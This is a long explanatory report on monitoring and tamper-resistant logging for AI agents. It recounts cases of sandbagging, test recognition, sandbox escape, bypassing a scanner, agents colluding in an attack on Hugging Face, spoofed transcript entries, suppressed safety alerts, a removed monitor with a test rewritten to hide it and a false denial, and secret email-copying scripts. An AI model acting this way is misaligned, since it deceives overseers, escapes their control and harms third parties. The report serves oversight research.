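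Astra's bad results are also harder to interpret because it may recognize that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes this, the test overstates the danger. But the institute notes that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they exceeded their permitted scope.

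### Deliberate underperformance

Capability tests have a different weakness, because a model can fail them on purpose. If a dangerous model seems incapable, its developer may release it with weaker safeguards. OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both reduced their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI knew the drop was deliberate because it had given the instruction and measured the normal score first. Without the normal score for comparison, 68.9% would look like the result of a less capable model trying its best.

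Part of OpenAI's production monitoring system then examined the full records with the instruction removed. It caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model. On a set of software tasks it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging, and only 2.1% when Astra had instructions to evade detection. These results led to OpenAI's admission that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. (Transformer quoted the admission without the word "reliably", which makes it stronger.)

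These tests measure what Astra can do when told to, so they don't show what it does unprompted. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it dislikes. The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage of safety research in tests that didn't prompt for it, but sabotage that only made the work mediocre would be hard to identify. At least one earlier model, o3, underperformed without being told to. In a scenario where a high score would block release, the released version sandbagged in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of the capabilities stage.

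Evaluators could check for sandbagging by comparing a model's test scores with its performance on ordinary work, where it usually has less reason to fail. This would work for programming but not for knowledge of weapons, which few legitimate tasks require. They could also train the model on some correct answers and see whether its score jumps, but in the institute's auditing game this did not reliably separate sandbagging models from harmless ones.

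### Hidden scoring

A model cannot tailor its answers to a scoring rule it does not know, but it can guess that one exists. In one scenario, o3 had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. It first reasoned that it could lie because the board had no way to check the copy, then considered that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the copy with the private answers. Suspecting a hidden check can restrain a model, but its behavior then does not show how it would act if it were sure that nobody was checking.

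Secrecy about scoring is also hard to maintain. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing how evaluations are designed. The models then scored better on safety benchmarks, even though they did not mention being tested. Published descriptions of evaluations could have the same effect if they enter a model's training data.

Tests can also lose their value through use. OpenAI warns that developers turn misconduct they catch in deployment into new evaluations and then work to improve the scores. This may favour models that are better at working out when someone is monitoring them. Developers therefore need to keep some tests out of this process, just as they keep some probes out of training.

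### Silent monitoring

A monitor can reveal a test by reacting to what the agent does. If an agent gets a warning immediately after trying something forbidden, it learns that it is being monitored and roughly what the monitor can detect. Lu's silent monitoring removes this cue by sending no findings back to the agent. Lu also protects the records from AI agents that help run the test, since those agents might interfere with the records too.

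Silent monitoring lets evaluators see what an agent does after its first violation. In Lu's example, an agent escapes from an inner sandbox but remains inside a larger controlled environment. An ordinary safeguard would stop it there, but evaluators monitoring silently can watch whether it looks for another way out or recruits another agent. They can relax some inner safeguards, but the outer boundary must stay in force. They must stop the run if it could affect real systems or people, exceeds the agreed limits, or becomes too hard to monitor.

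A warning might stop an agent after its first violation, but a silent monitor lets it continue until it finishes or the controls shut it down. Silent monitoring therefore suits contained tests better than daily use, where each uncorrected mistake could harm someone. Evaluators can still fix the model afterwards, but if they train it on the findings, the same test becomes weaker evidence about the new version.

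Silent monitoring removes only the cues that come from the monitor. An agent may still recognise a test from an artificial task or a flaw in the simulation, and Lu accepts that it may also realise it is being monitored. The outer controls therefore have to work even if the agent changes its behaviour to evade the monitor.

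## What monitoring of deployed AI agents has recorded

Evaluators can only test situations they think of. Developers who use AI agents in their own work can also record what the agents do on real tasks rather than staged tests. OpenAI has published several accounts of what it found this way, including two cases in which agents weakened the monitoring.

### Routine monitoring of coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews sessions after they end. It checks the agent's reasoning and tool use for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor graded suspicious sessions by severity, and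 the more serious ones went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

By then the system had raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. Some agents had disguised commands or tried to upload files to the public internet, apparently because they pursued their tasks too aggressively. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage or sandbagging.

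How reassuring this is depends on the monitor's miss rate, which OpenAI could not calculate from these records. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every problem that employees reported independently, as well as others they did not report. But employees tend to notice conspicuous problems, which are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 sessions, 100 of them conspicuously. The monitor catches all 100 conspicuous cases and 300 of the other 900, while employees report 20 of the conspicuous ones. The monitor has then caught every case that employees reported but missed 600 of the 1,000.

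Agreement between the monitor and employees would be better evidence if employees found their cases by reading randomly chosen sessions. Even then, 20 matches out of 20 would not prove much, because a monitor that misses 14% of cases would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

GPT-5.4 Thinking sometimes reviewed sessions by agents running on the same model, which also created a risk of common-cause failure. OpenAI responded that several monitors, including older models, read each session. However, these monitors all depend on the same record.

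### Judging a whole sequence of actions

A review after the session cannot stop anything the agent does during it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this became a problem with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and then posted its results on GitHub.

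In another case, a security scanner blocked the model, which then found a way past it. The model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was trying to bypass the scanner. A control that approves or blocks one action at a time can miss such behaviour because each step may look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

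One of those misses was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on the machine it was using, but it did no damage because it timed out. The low rating seems to reflect what happened rather than what the agent tried to do, and a monitor that misses a failed attempt may also miss a successful one. The replay also used only cases that OpenAI already knew about, and the model did not always repeat its earlier actions. The replay could show that the new monitor was better than the old safeguards, but not how much both had missed.

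### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published that account on July 20, the same day it linked its own agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a server that supplied them with software, and about 700 joined the attack.

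OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests. The coverage figure from March applied to coding work and did not measure how much the company could see elsewhere. The warnings came mainly from security tools that monitored the network and servers.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an alert on June 27, two weeks before the attack. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A second alert followed on July 5, after the agents' activity had disabled the server. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, three days before an alert about unusual credential use led OpenAI to investigate.

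The security tools had therefore provided evidence the agents could not easily suppress, but the people who received it did not understand its importance. Another team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know what that activity meant.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about their plans. But the claim was made with hindsight, after OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its investigation. The claim also assumes that the security team would have stopped the run, which the on-call staff did not do in June. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the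 most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Records within the agents' reach

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes two main sources: more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. The agents could have changed some of the available records more easily than others.

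| Record | Could the agents change it? | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Log files inside an agent's sandbox | Yes | Some agents tried to delete entries, but the transcripts did not depend on these files |
| Messages on the shared server | Possibly, once agents had administrator access | Agents tried to edit and delete messages, with no known success |
| Commands and results in the transcripts | Yes, by interfering with the system that ran the commands | At least 96 transcripts contained false entries |
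| Earlier entries in the transcripts | Possibly, by forcing a reset that erased recent activity | Agents tried this, with no known success |
| The server's storage, which OpenAI preserved on July 5 | Not after OpenAI took the server offline | Evidence of the earlier break-in |

To compare the two main sources, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts were missing some activity, so they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. The transcripts also matched Hugging Face's account of when it cut the agents off.

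An agent would have had to remove a message from both the server and its transcript to hide it from this comparison. The comparison is weaker evidence about later events because agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure by July 19, and OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the copy, but could not rule it out. They also note that a successful reset would have erased some of the evidence that it had happened.

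### Why the agents wanted to change their transcripts

At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. An earlier estimate, with looser criteria, was around 50%. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, which showed one command while the system ran another. This was the kind of tampering Stuxnet carried out, though Wijk and colleagues call it spoofing. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

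An agent had to take visible steps to set up this technique, and these remained in its transcript. More sophisticated tampering might have escaped the investigators, but they thought this unlikely because they would have expected to see intermediate attempts between the crude tests and a perfect deception.

In every case observed, the agents' stated aim was to fool the test's automated scorer rather than people. Many agents had an impossible task and had worked out the expected answer by cheating. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained this way, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Their attempts to evade it damaged records that human investigators later needed.

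The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their chain of thought, although any scorer that read the full transcript would have seen it. Wijk and colleagues suggest that, because OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought out of training, the agents may have learned to ignore the possibility of scorers reading it. If so, this real incident is evidence that keeping a channel out of training makes a system less likely to interfere with it. But the agents may instead have got the idea from the published description of the test, and nobody has run the experiment that would show which explanation is right.

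### The independence of the investigation

The investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project but did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no specific lie in the analyses, but were not confident that they would have detected one. They checked excerpts by hand, which can catch invented evidence but not evidence that the analysis agents left out.

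OpenAI also influenced the investigation. It chose the dates and agreed on seven questions, which left out the earlier message boards in training and the break-in to its own infrastructure after July 13. The investigators could not query the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

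Critics objected that a report should not be called independent if the company under investigation can redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Wijk and colleagues partly accept this. They took no payment from OpenAI apart from about $400,000 of free computing credits. They say that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

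The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to those conclusions. The statement could not stop OpenAI from removing something important, but the investigators could have refused to make it if OpenAI had done so. Its value depends on their willingness to refuse, and it does not cover questions they had agreed not to investigate.

### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

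The Hugging Face agents tampered with records to pass a test. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work weakened the company's monitoring system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both in detail.

On October 3, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to create evaluation tasks from employee feedback on Slack, and told it not to post anything there while searching. When the monitor attached to this work stalled, the agent first decided that the instruction did not apply to automatic safety alerts. A subagent, a second agent handling part of the job, agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The main agent then reversed its decision and ordered them suppressed, and the subagent emptied their recipient lists. The main agent told the researcher only that it had sent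 no messages.

The monitor kept recording its findings, so the evidence survived, but no alert reached a person because the agent interfered with the last step between the monitor and its human readers. Protecting the log would not have prevented this.

In the second case, on October 6, a user asked a GPT-6 Astra agent to copy part of a reference program without changing the user's existing tools. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the work to a subagent, it weakened this instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents then treated that as permission to remove it. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required it to be absent, so the test would have failed if anyone later restored the monitor. Astra did not mention the change when it reported the work was done. When the user asked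 directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that alerts the security team immediately, and its systems did not automatically stop either run. OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring turned off. It was still monitoring the agent but not the new software, so the record of an agent's own session could be complete while further work went unrecorded.

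OpenAI uses an automatic reviewer that can block a coding agent's actions, and has given it specific instructions to stop attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI had already expected the reviewer to block attempts to get round security measures. It also plans to require a documented argument that monitoring is adequate (a safety case) for every category of workload, and to shut down automatically any workload that falls short. The shutdown rule could be stronger than the reviewer, which has to recognise an attempt to disable monitoring, because the rule only has to detect that monitoring is missing. This depends on agents being unable to change the system that enforces the rule.

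### Literal reading or a tendency to evade

One explanation is that the agents read their instructions too literally. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that, according to OpenAI, both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that the company thought the behaviour might be what it calls "benign" over-persistence. Each agent had an instruction it could interpret as permitting its actions, and a practical reason to finish the job.

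The other explanation is that the models tend to avoid being monitored and look for a way to justify doing so. The Sol agent had reached the sensible interpretation and then dropped it, and the Astra agent had an explicit order to leave the monitor alone. Literal obedience also does not easily explain Astra's denial, although a model might make the same false denial about any unwanted change to a program.

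Both misreadings led to less monitoring, but this may be due to how the cases came to light, since OpenAI's report was about monitoring failures. Nobody is likely to publish a report about an agent that misreads an instruction and removes an unimportant feature, or leaves in a monitor that the user wanted to replace. Two cases chosen because monitoring suffered cannot show that agents misread instructions about monitoring more often than other instructions.

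OpenAI plans three kinds of test to distinguish these explanations. The first is paired evaluations, in which researchers could give agents two versions of a task that differ only in whether the part at risk is a monitor or some other component. For example, if agents wrongly remove the other component in 20 of 100 runs and the monitor in about 20 of 100, careless reading is enough to explain the removals. If they instead remove the monitor in 45 of 100, they are probably treating monitoring differently. This comparison could also show whether agents lie more often about removing a monitor than about other changes.

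The second test restarts an agent many times from the same point in its work and measures how often it makes the same choice. If the Sol agent suppressed the alerts in nearly every continuation, its instructions and earlier reasoning would have made that choice almost inevitable. If it did so in only one of a hundred, a test that ran each task once would probably miss the problem. Finally, OpenAI plans to probe the models' activations, which might show whether an agent represents the monitor as something to avoid even when it writes only about instructions. Probes can react to irrelevant features, and models may recognise the paired tasks as tests, so none of these methods is likely to be decisive alone.

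OpenAI said in October that it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. The explanation matters for how developers train models, because clearer instructions might fix a misreading but would not remove a motive. It matters less for designing the monitoring system, because overseers lose the same evidence either way.

### Failures that leave no report

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on November 18. An agent whose context had been reset wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them and sent no email, so a monitor that recorded only completed actions, such as a mail gateway, would have missed the behaviour. OpenAI was uncertain of the cause but thought it might be training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that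 an agent reads.

Like the known cases of deceived sensors, these reports show that particular failures can happen in working systems, but they do not show how often similar failures go undetected. OpenAI's guidance for outside developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the company's monitoring can miss problems and that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions.

The growing number of reports during 2026 also does not show that agents were behaving worse. Suppose a company detects 10 cases one month and 20 the next. The agents may have misbehaved twice as often, or they may have misbehaved 40 times in both months while the monitor improved from catching a quarter of the cases to catching half. OpenAI changed its models, its monitors and the range of work it monitored during the year, so readers cannot separate these effects using the published cases. To measure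 what a monitor misses, someone has to introduce a known number of cases and count how many it catches.

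## Designs that keep records out of the system's reach

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could rely most on the server storage that OpenAI had taken offline, because the agents could no longer reach it. Since the 1970s, engineers have worked on ways to keep records out of a program's reach while it runs. Their designs mainly prevent tampering and gaps in the record, and most do little against spoofing.

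### The reference monitor

James Anderson, a computer security consultant, described the reference monitor in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which needed to stop hostile programs on a shared computer from reading other users' secrets. A program that wants to open a file has to ask the reference monitor, which checks the request against a set of permissions and allows or refuses it. The same checkpoint can record every request. Anderson set three requirements:

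- It must be tamper-proof, so that the programs it controls cannot change its code or its rules.
- It must always be invoked, so that no program can reach a file or a connection by another route.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A log in a folder that the agent can edit fails the first requirement, and a monitor attached to only some of the agent's tools fails the second. The size limit is the hardest to satisfy. In 2009, Australian researchers proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which starts programs and controls their access to files and networks. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. By comparison, the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines.

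A monitor for AI agents can stay small if its rules are simple. Lu points out that a network policy can block access to the public internet without analyzing the agent's plan for its task. *Tether* (2026) describes a system of this kind, which monitors agents at the operating-system level and includes machine-checked verification of its policy rules.

A reference monitor prevents an agent from acting unrecorded or outside its permissions, but not from misusing those permissions. If an agent is allowed to send email, the monitor will let it send a dishonest message and record that message accurately.

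### Recording at the host and the network

An agent might log its work as "ran the tests", while the kernel can record every program, file and connection involved without the agent's cooperation. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reports a claim by Sysdig, a company that sells such monitoring, that kernel monitoring shows about seven processes (running programs) for each action an agent logs. One ordinary command often starts several programs, so this ratio does not mean that agents hide most of what they do.

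Sysdig also claims that a rogue agent cannot tamper with its kernel record. This is true only if the agent doesn't gain administrator rights, because an administrator can usually switch off or replace the recording software. Recorders on separate hardware could keep working even if the host is compromised. In September, the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) published a reference design that monitors agents in hardware as well as software.

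Recording traffic on the network also works if an agent takes over its host, but it misses everything the agent does within one machine. If the traffic is encrypted, the recorder may capture only its destination and volume. Neither method shows why the agent acted. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that conventional monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour. They recommended recording the model's reasoning too, although the model itself writes that record.

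The systems an agent acts on also keep records. A bank logs the payments it receives, and an agent can't edit that log without breaking into the bank. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, recommends using these logs as evidence and treating the agent's report of its own actions as only a claim. But these logs identify an account, and several agents may share one account or use a person's. Investigators can tell which agent acted only if each has its own credentials.

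### A required gateway

A gateway is a machine through which all traffic between the agents and the outside world must pass. It can record the traffic, hold it for approval or block it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to limit agents to a strict list of approved destinations where possible, and to route any network access they need through a monitored gateway. (NSA and CISA are the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The US government now calls AI "super intelligence".)

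A gateway gives overseers a single place to look, but its record is complete only if there is no route around it. The three agencies tell developers to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations, so developers have to keep searching for such routes themselves.

Agents can also misuse approved destinations. A rule that checked only the destination would have allowed the messages that the Hugging Face agents exchanged through their software server. The gateway can decrypt traffic to inspect its content, but then passwords and private messages pass through one machine in readable form. Developers also have to choose whether a gateway failure blocks all traffic, which stops the agents' work, or lets it through unrecorded.

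### Separate custody

A recorder can send a copy of each entry straight to a custodian, meaning a different team or company with its own machines, accounts and credentials. The recorder's account should be able to add entries but not to read, change or delete them. Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting entries before a fixed date.

A one-way link protects the archive physically. One common design is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at the agent's end and only a receiver at the custodian's. Nothing can travel back, so an agent cannot browse the archive or learn what the monitor has found. This makes the link suitable for silent monitoring, but it also prevents the custodian's computer from acknowledging entries or requesting missing ones. Numbering the entries at least lets the custodian detect a loss. If 41, 42 and 44 arrive, 43 is missing.

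Storing records outside the system's control protects entries after they arrive, but it does not ensure that they are true, and hostile text can still travel along a one-way link to the software that reads it. The key practices described in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* therefore advise developers to treat a monitored model's output as possibly containing attacks on the monitor.

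### A chain of three entries

A log can also be built so that any later change is detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives it too. In a hash-chained log, each hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i)

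Suppose an agent's log lists three payments of £20, £500 and £30. Let H be a toy hash function that returns the last three digits of 7 × h_{i−1} + entry_i, with h_0 = 0. Someone later changes the second payment to £50.

| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Payment after the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | 20 | £20 | 20 |
| 2 | £500 | 640 | £50 | 190 |
| 3 | £30 | 510 | £30 | 360 |

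If a custodian has kept the latest hash, 510, an auditor who recalculates the chain and gets 360 knows that someone has changed the log. The auditor would also notice if someone deleted the last entry, because the chain would end at 640. But if the only copy of the latest hash is in the log, whoever edits the payment can replace all the hashes, and the chain will look correct.

The toy function is too weak for real use, since changing the third payment to £180 would bring the final hash back to 510. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a match for it.

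The hash chain reveals tampering but does not prevent it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. With only the final hash, the auditor cannot tell which entry changed or recover the original, so the custodian should also keep a copy of the entries. Entries are protected only once a hash that covers them reaches the custodian. If the system sends a hash every hour, an agent with access to the log can rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected.

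A chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, such as the email in Zhao's example. If the agent also paid someone £900 without logging it, the three recorded payments would still give 510, and only another record, such as the bank's statement, would show the fourth payment.

It also cannot reveal that an entry was false from the start. Suppose the payment program sends £500 but reports £50 to the logger. The logger accurately records £50, the custodian stores 360, and every later check also gives 360.

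### Everything the agent starts

An agent can start other programs, schedule jobs for later and pass work to other agents. If someone has to attach a monitor to each one separately, any they miss will run unrecorded. Agents may also launch new software with monitoring turned off, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

On a single machine, the kernel records which process started which, so each new process can inherit its parent's monitoring. *Tether* tracks an agent's tree of processes, the files they use and their network calls. The agent should have no setting that turns this inheritance off.

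A process tree does not extend to other machines. Lu proposes that test environments record all the work each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use, in a log that agents cannot modify. When evaluators stop a run, a controller uses this log to cancel related work and revoke access. An independent verifier then checks for any remaining processes, pending tasks or active permissions. If a task is missing from the log, it may remain after the shutdown, or evaluators may have to stop unrelated work to be sure of ending it.

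Developers can depend less on complete records if they issue credentials and network connections only to monitored programs. An unmonitored program may still run, but it will have access to little. This works only if agents cannot change the system that issues credentials and connections or obtain credentials elsewhere.

### From the alarm to a person

In one of the October cases, an agent stopped a monitor's alerts from reaching anyone, although the monitor kept recording. The list of recipients, the account that sends the alerts and the thresholds that trigger them therefore need the same protection as the log. The agent's credentials should not allow it to change any of them.

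Overseers can detect a broken alarm by testing it frequently. For example, the monitor could send a test alert every 10 minutes to the service that notifies staff. If 20 minutes pass without one, a separate timer notifies staff by another route. The test alert has to go through the same recipient list as a real one, because a signal that only confirmed the monitor was running would not have revealed the October failure.

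The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want developers to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. If agents keep working while the monitor is down, overseers may learn of harm only afterwards. Stopping the agents limits this risk, but it means that every monitor fault interrupts their work. No delivery system can ensure that the recipient understands an alert, as OpenAI's response to the early warnings in June showed.

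### What official guidance asks for

The US agencies published their ten key practices on October 16, 2026, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Eleven days later, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out NIST's principles for giving agents identities and permissions. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. CISA's logging architecture, which Help Net Security summarises in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), covers government computer systems in general.

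| Document | Status | On tamper evidence | On separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key practices, October 2026 | Voluntary | Keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that allow investigators to reconstruct actions, tool calls and reasoning | Ensure that agents cannot access or interfere with monitoring processes and logs |
| NIST tenets, October 2026 | Starting blueprint | Record actions in a tamper-evident trail | Ensure that the agent cannot alter the trail |
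| Singapore Consensus companion report, July 2026 | Expert advice | Keep tamper-evident logs of actions | Make the means of stopping an agent independent of the agent's control |
| CISA logging architecture, August 2026 | Guidance for US federal agencies | Use unalterable storage for records that may serve as evidence | Treat logging systems as security-critical, and do not let an analysis platform hold the only lasting copy |
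| EU AI Act | Law, with logging duties from December 2027 | No explicit requirement in the logging articles | No explicit requirement in the logging articles |

The key practices go furthest on protecting the monitors themselves, advising developers to have people and AI systems attack the monitors and to confirm that monitoring and logging work before restarting after an incident. The practices cover the model, the harness, the host and the network. The TechRadar article objects that this leaves out identity records, such as the access tokens a deployed agent uses to act on other companies' systems. Its author's firm sells security services, but the objection is relevant here because agents do not write these records.

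NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The companion report by Bengio and colleagues, who call its findings exploratory, recommends that logs capture each tool call with its parameters and output, and that monitors be able to read the logs in real time.

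The EU AI Act is binding but requires less. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A log that the system could edit might satisfy the wording of the logging articles, although the Act's separate cybersecurity requirements could still apply. The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, so a coding agent inside an AI company may not count as high-risk.

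According to the National Law Review article, the voluntary guidance's key practices are likely to become a benchmark in court for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

### What it costs

Detailed records take up a lot of space. Suppose a company's agents carry out 50 million actions a day, each involving seven processes, and each process produces one kilobyte of records. That makes 350 gigabytes a day, or about 128 terabytes a year. CISA suggests keeping only the data that analysts need immediately in fast, expensive storage. Its baseline for federal agencies is six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. Short retention would be risky. According to TechRadar, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police went undetected for 72 days, by which time a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of it to examine.

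These records contain users' messages, files and sometimes passwords. The key practices call for developers to retain the system's reasoning and even rejected tool calls where investigators need them, and the National Law Review article advises companies to reconcile this retention with privacy law before an incident. Write-once storage makes it harder to delete personal data on request. One solution is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. If the chain is built from the encrypted entries, auditors can still check it after the key is destroyed.

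Recording an agent's actions need not slow it down, but checking each action before it happens does. If an agent takes 5,000 actions and each automatic check takes 50 milliseconds, the checks add about four minutes. If people also have to approve 1% of the actions and spend two minutes on each, the approvals add another 100 minutes. Developers therefore have reason to reserve human approval for actions that are hard to undo.

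Someone also has to read the records, and participants in the NIST workshop warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. AI systems can read the records faster, but CISA's architecture treats their output as derived data, not an authoritative record of events. The key practices advise investigators to have people verify the important facts and to cross-check those facts with models from outside the family under investigation.

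### Code and administrators

All these designs depend on software working correctly, and AI agents may write some of that software. An agent that edits the gateway's rules or the program that checks the hash chain is working on the controls that apply to it. Reading the source code may not reveal a flaw. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in 1984 how a compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) could insert a flaw that appears nowhere in the source code. This is a practical reason for Anderson's size limit. People can closely review a few thousand lines and build them with tools the agents have not modified, but they cannot do this for everything agents write.

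Separate custody also shifts trust to the custodian's administrators, who may be able to delete records or change who can read them. An agent that obtains an administrator's credentials gains the same powers. If two administrators must approve any deletion, an agent cannot delete records with one stolen account, but it could still do so by taking over a login system that both accounts share.

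## Tests and outside audits of monitoring systems

A record that an agent cannot alter is of little use if the monitor misses the misconduct in it. Developers test for this by planting known cases of bad behaviour and counting how many the monitor catches.

### Planted cases

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, examines how OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitoring systems. Both companies use offline monitoring, in which AI models review transcripts of agents' work after the agents have acted. They test the monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct containing harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. If a monitor flags 270 of 300 of these attacks, its catch rate is 90%.

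A transcript invented from scratch may look so unlike real work that the monitor flags it for that reason alone. *A pipeline for generating synthetic sabotage trajectories* describes a way to reduce this problem by turning harmless transcripts of real coding work (here, from Redwood Research) into transcripts of sabotage. Testers can also run the monitor on the harmless originals to see how often it raises false alarms on nearly identical material.

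Flagging is only one of the steps that lead to a response. Some sessions may never reach the monitor, later filters can discard what it flags, and a human reviewer may dismiss what remains. GovAI found that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a person. OpenAI cites the agreement between its monitor and its employees' reports as evidence, but GovAI thinks this may also reveal little. GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge how effective either company's offline monitoring is overall. It knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

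Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' sessions. Its monitor flags 95% of the attacks in those sessions, the filters pass on 80% of the flagged attacks, and reviewers escalate 90% of the ones they see. The share of attacks that leads to a response is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 62%

The company could truthfully publish the 95% and leave readers with much too favourable an impression.

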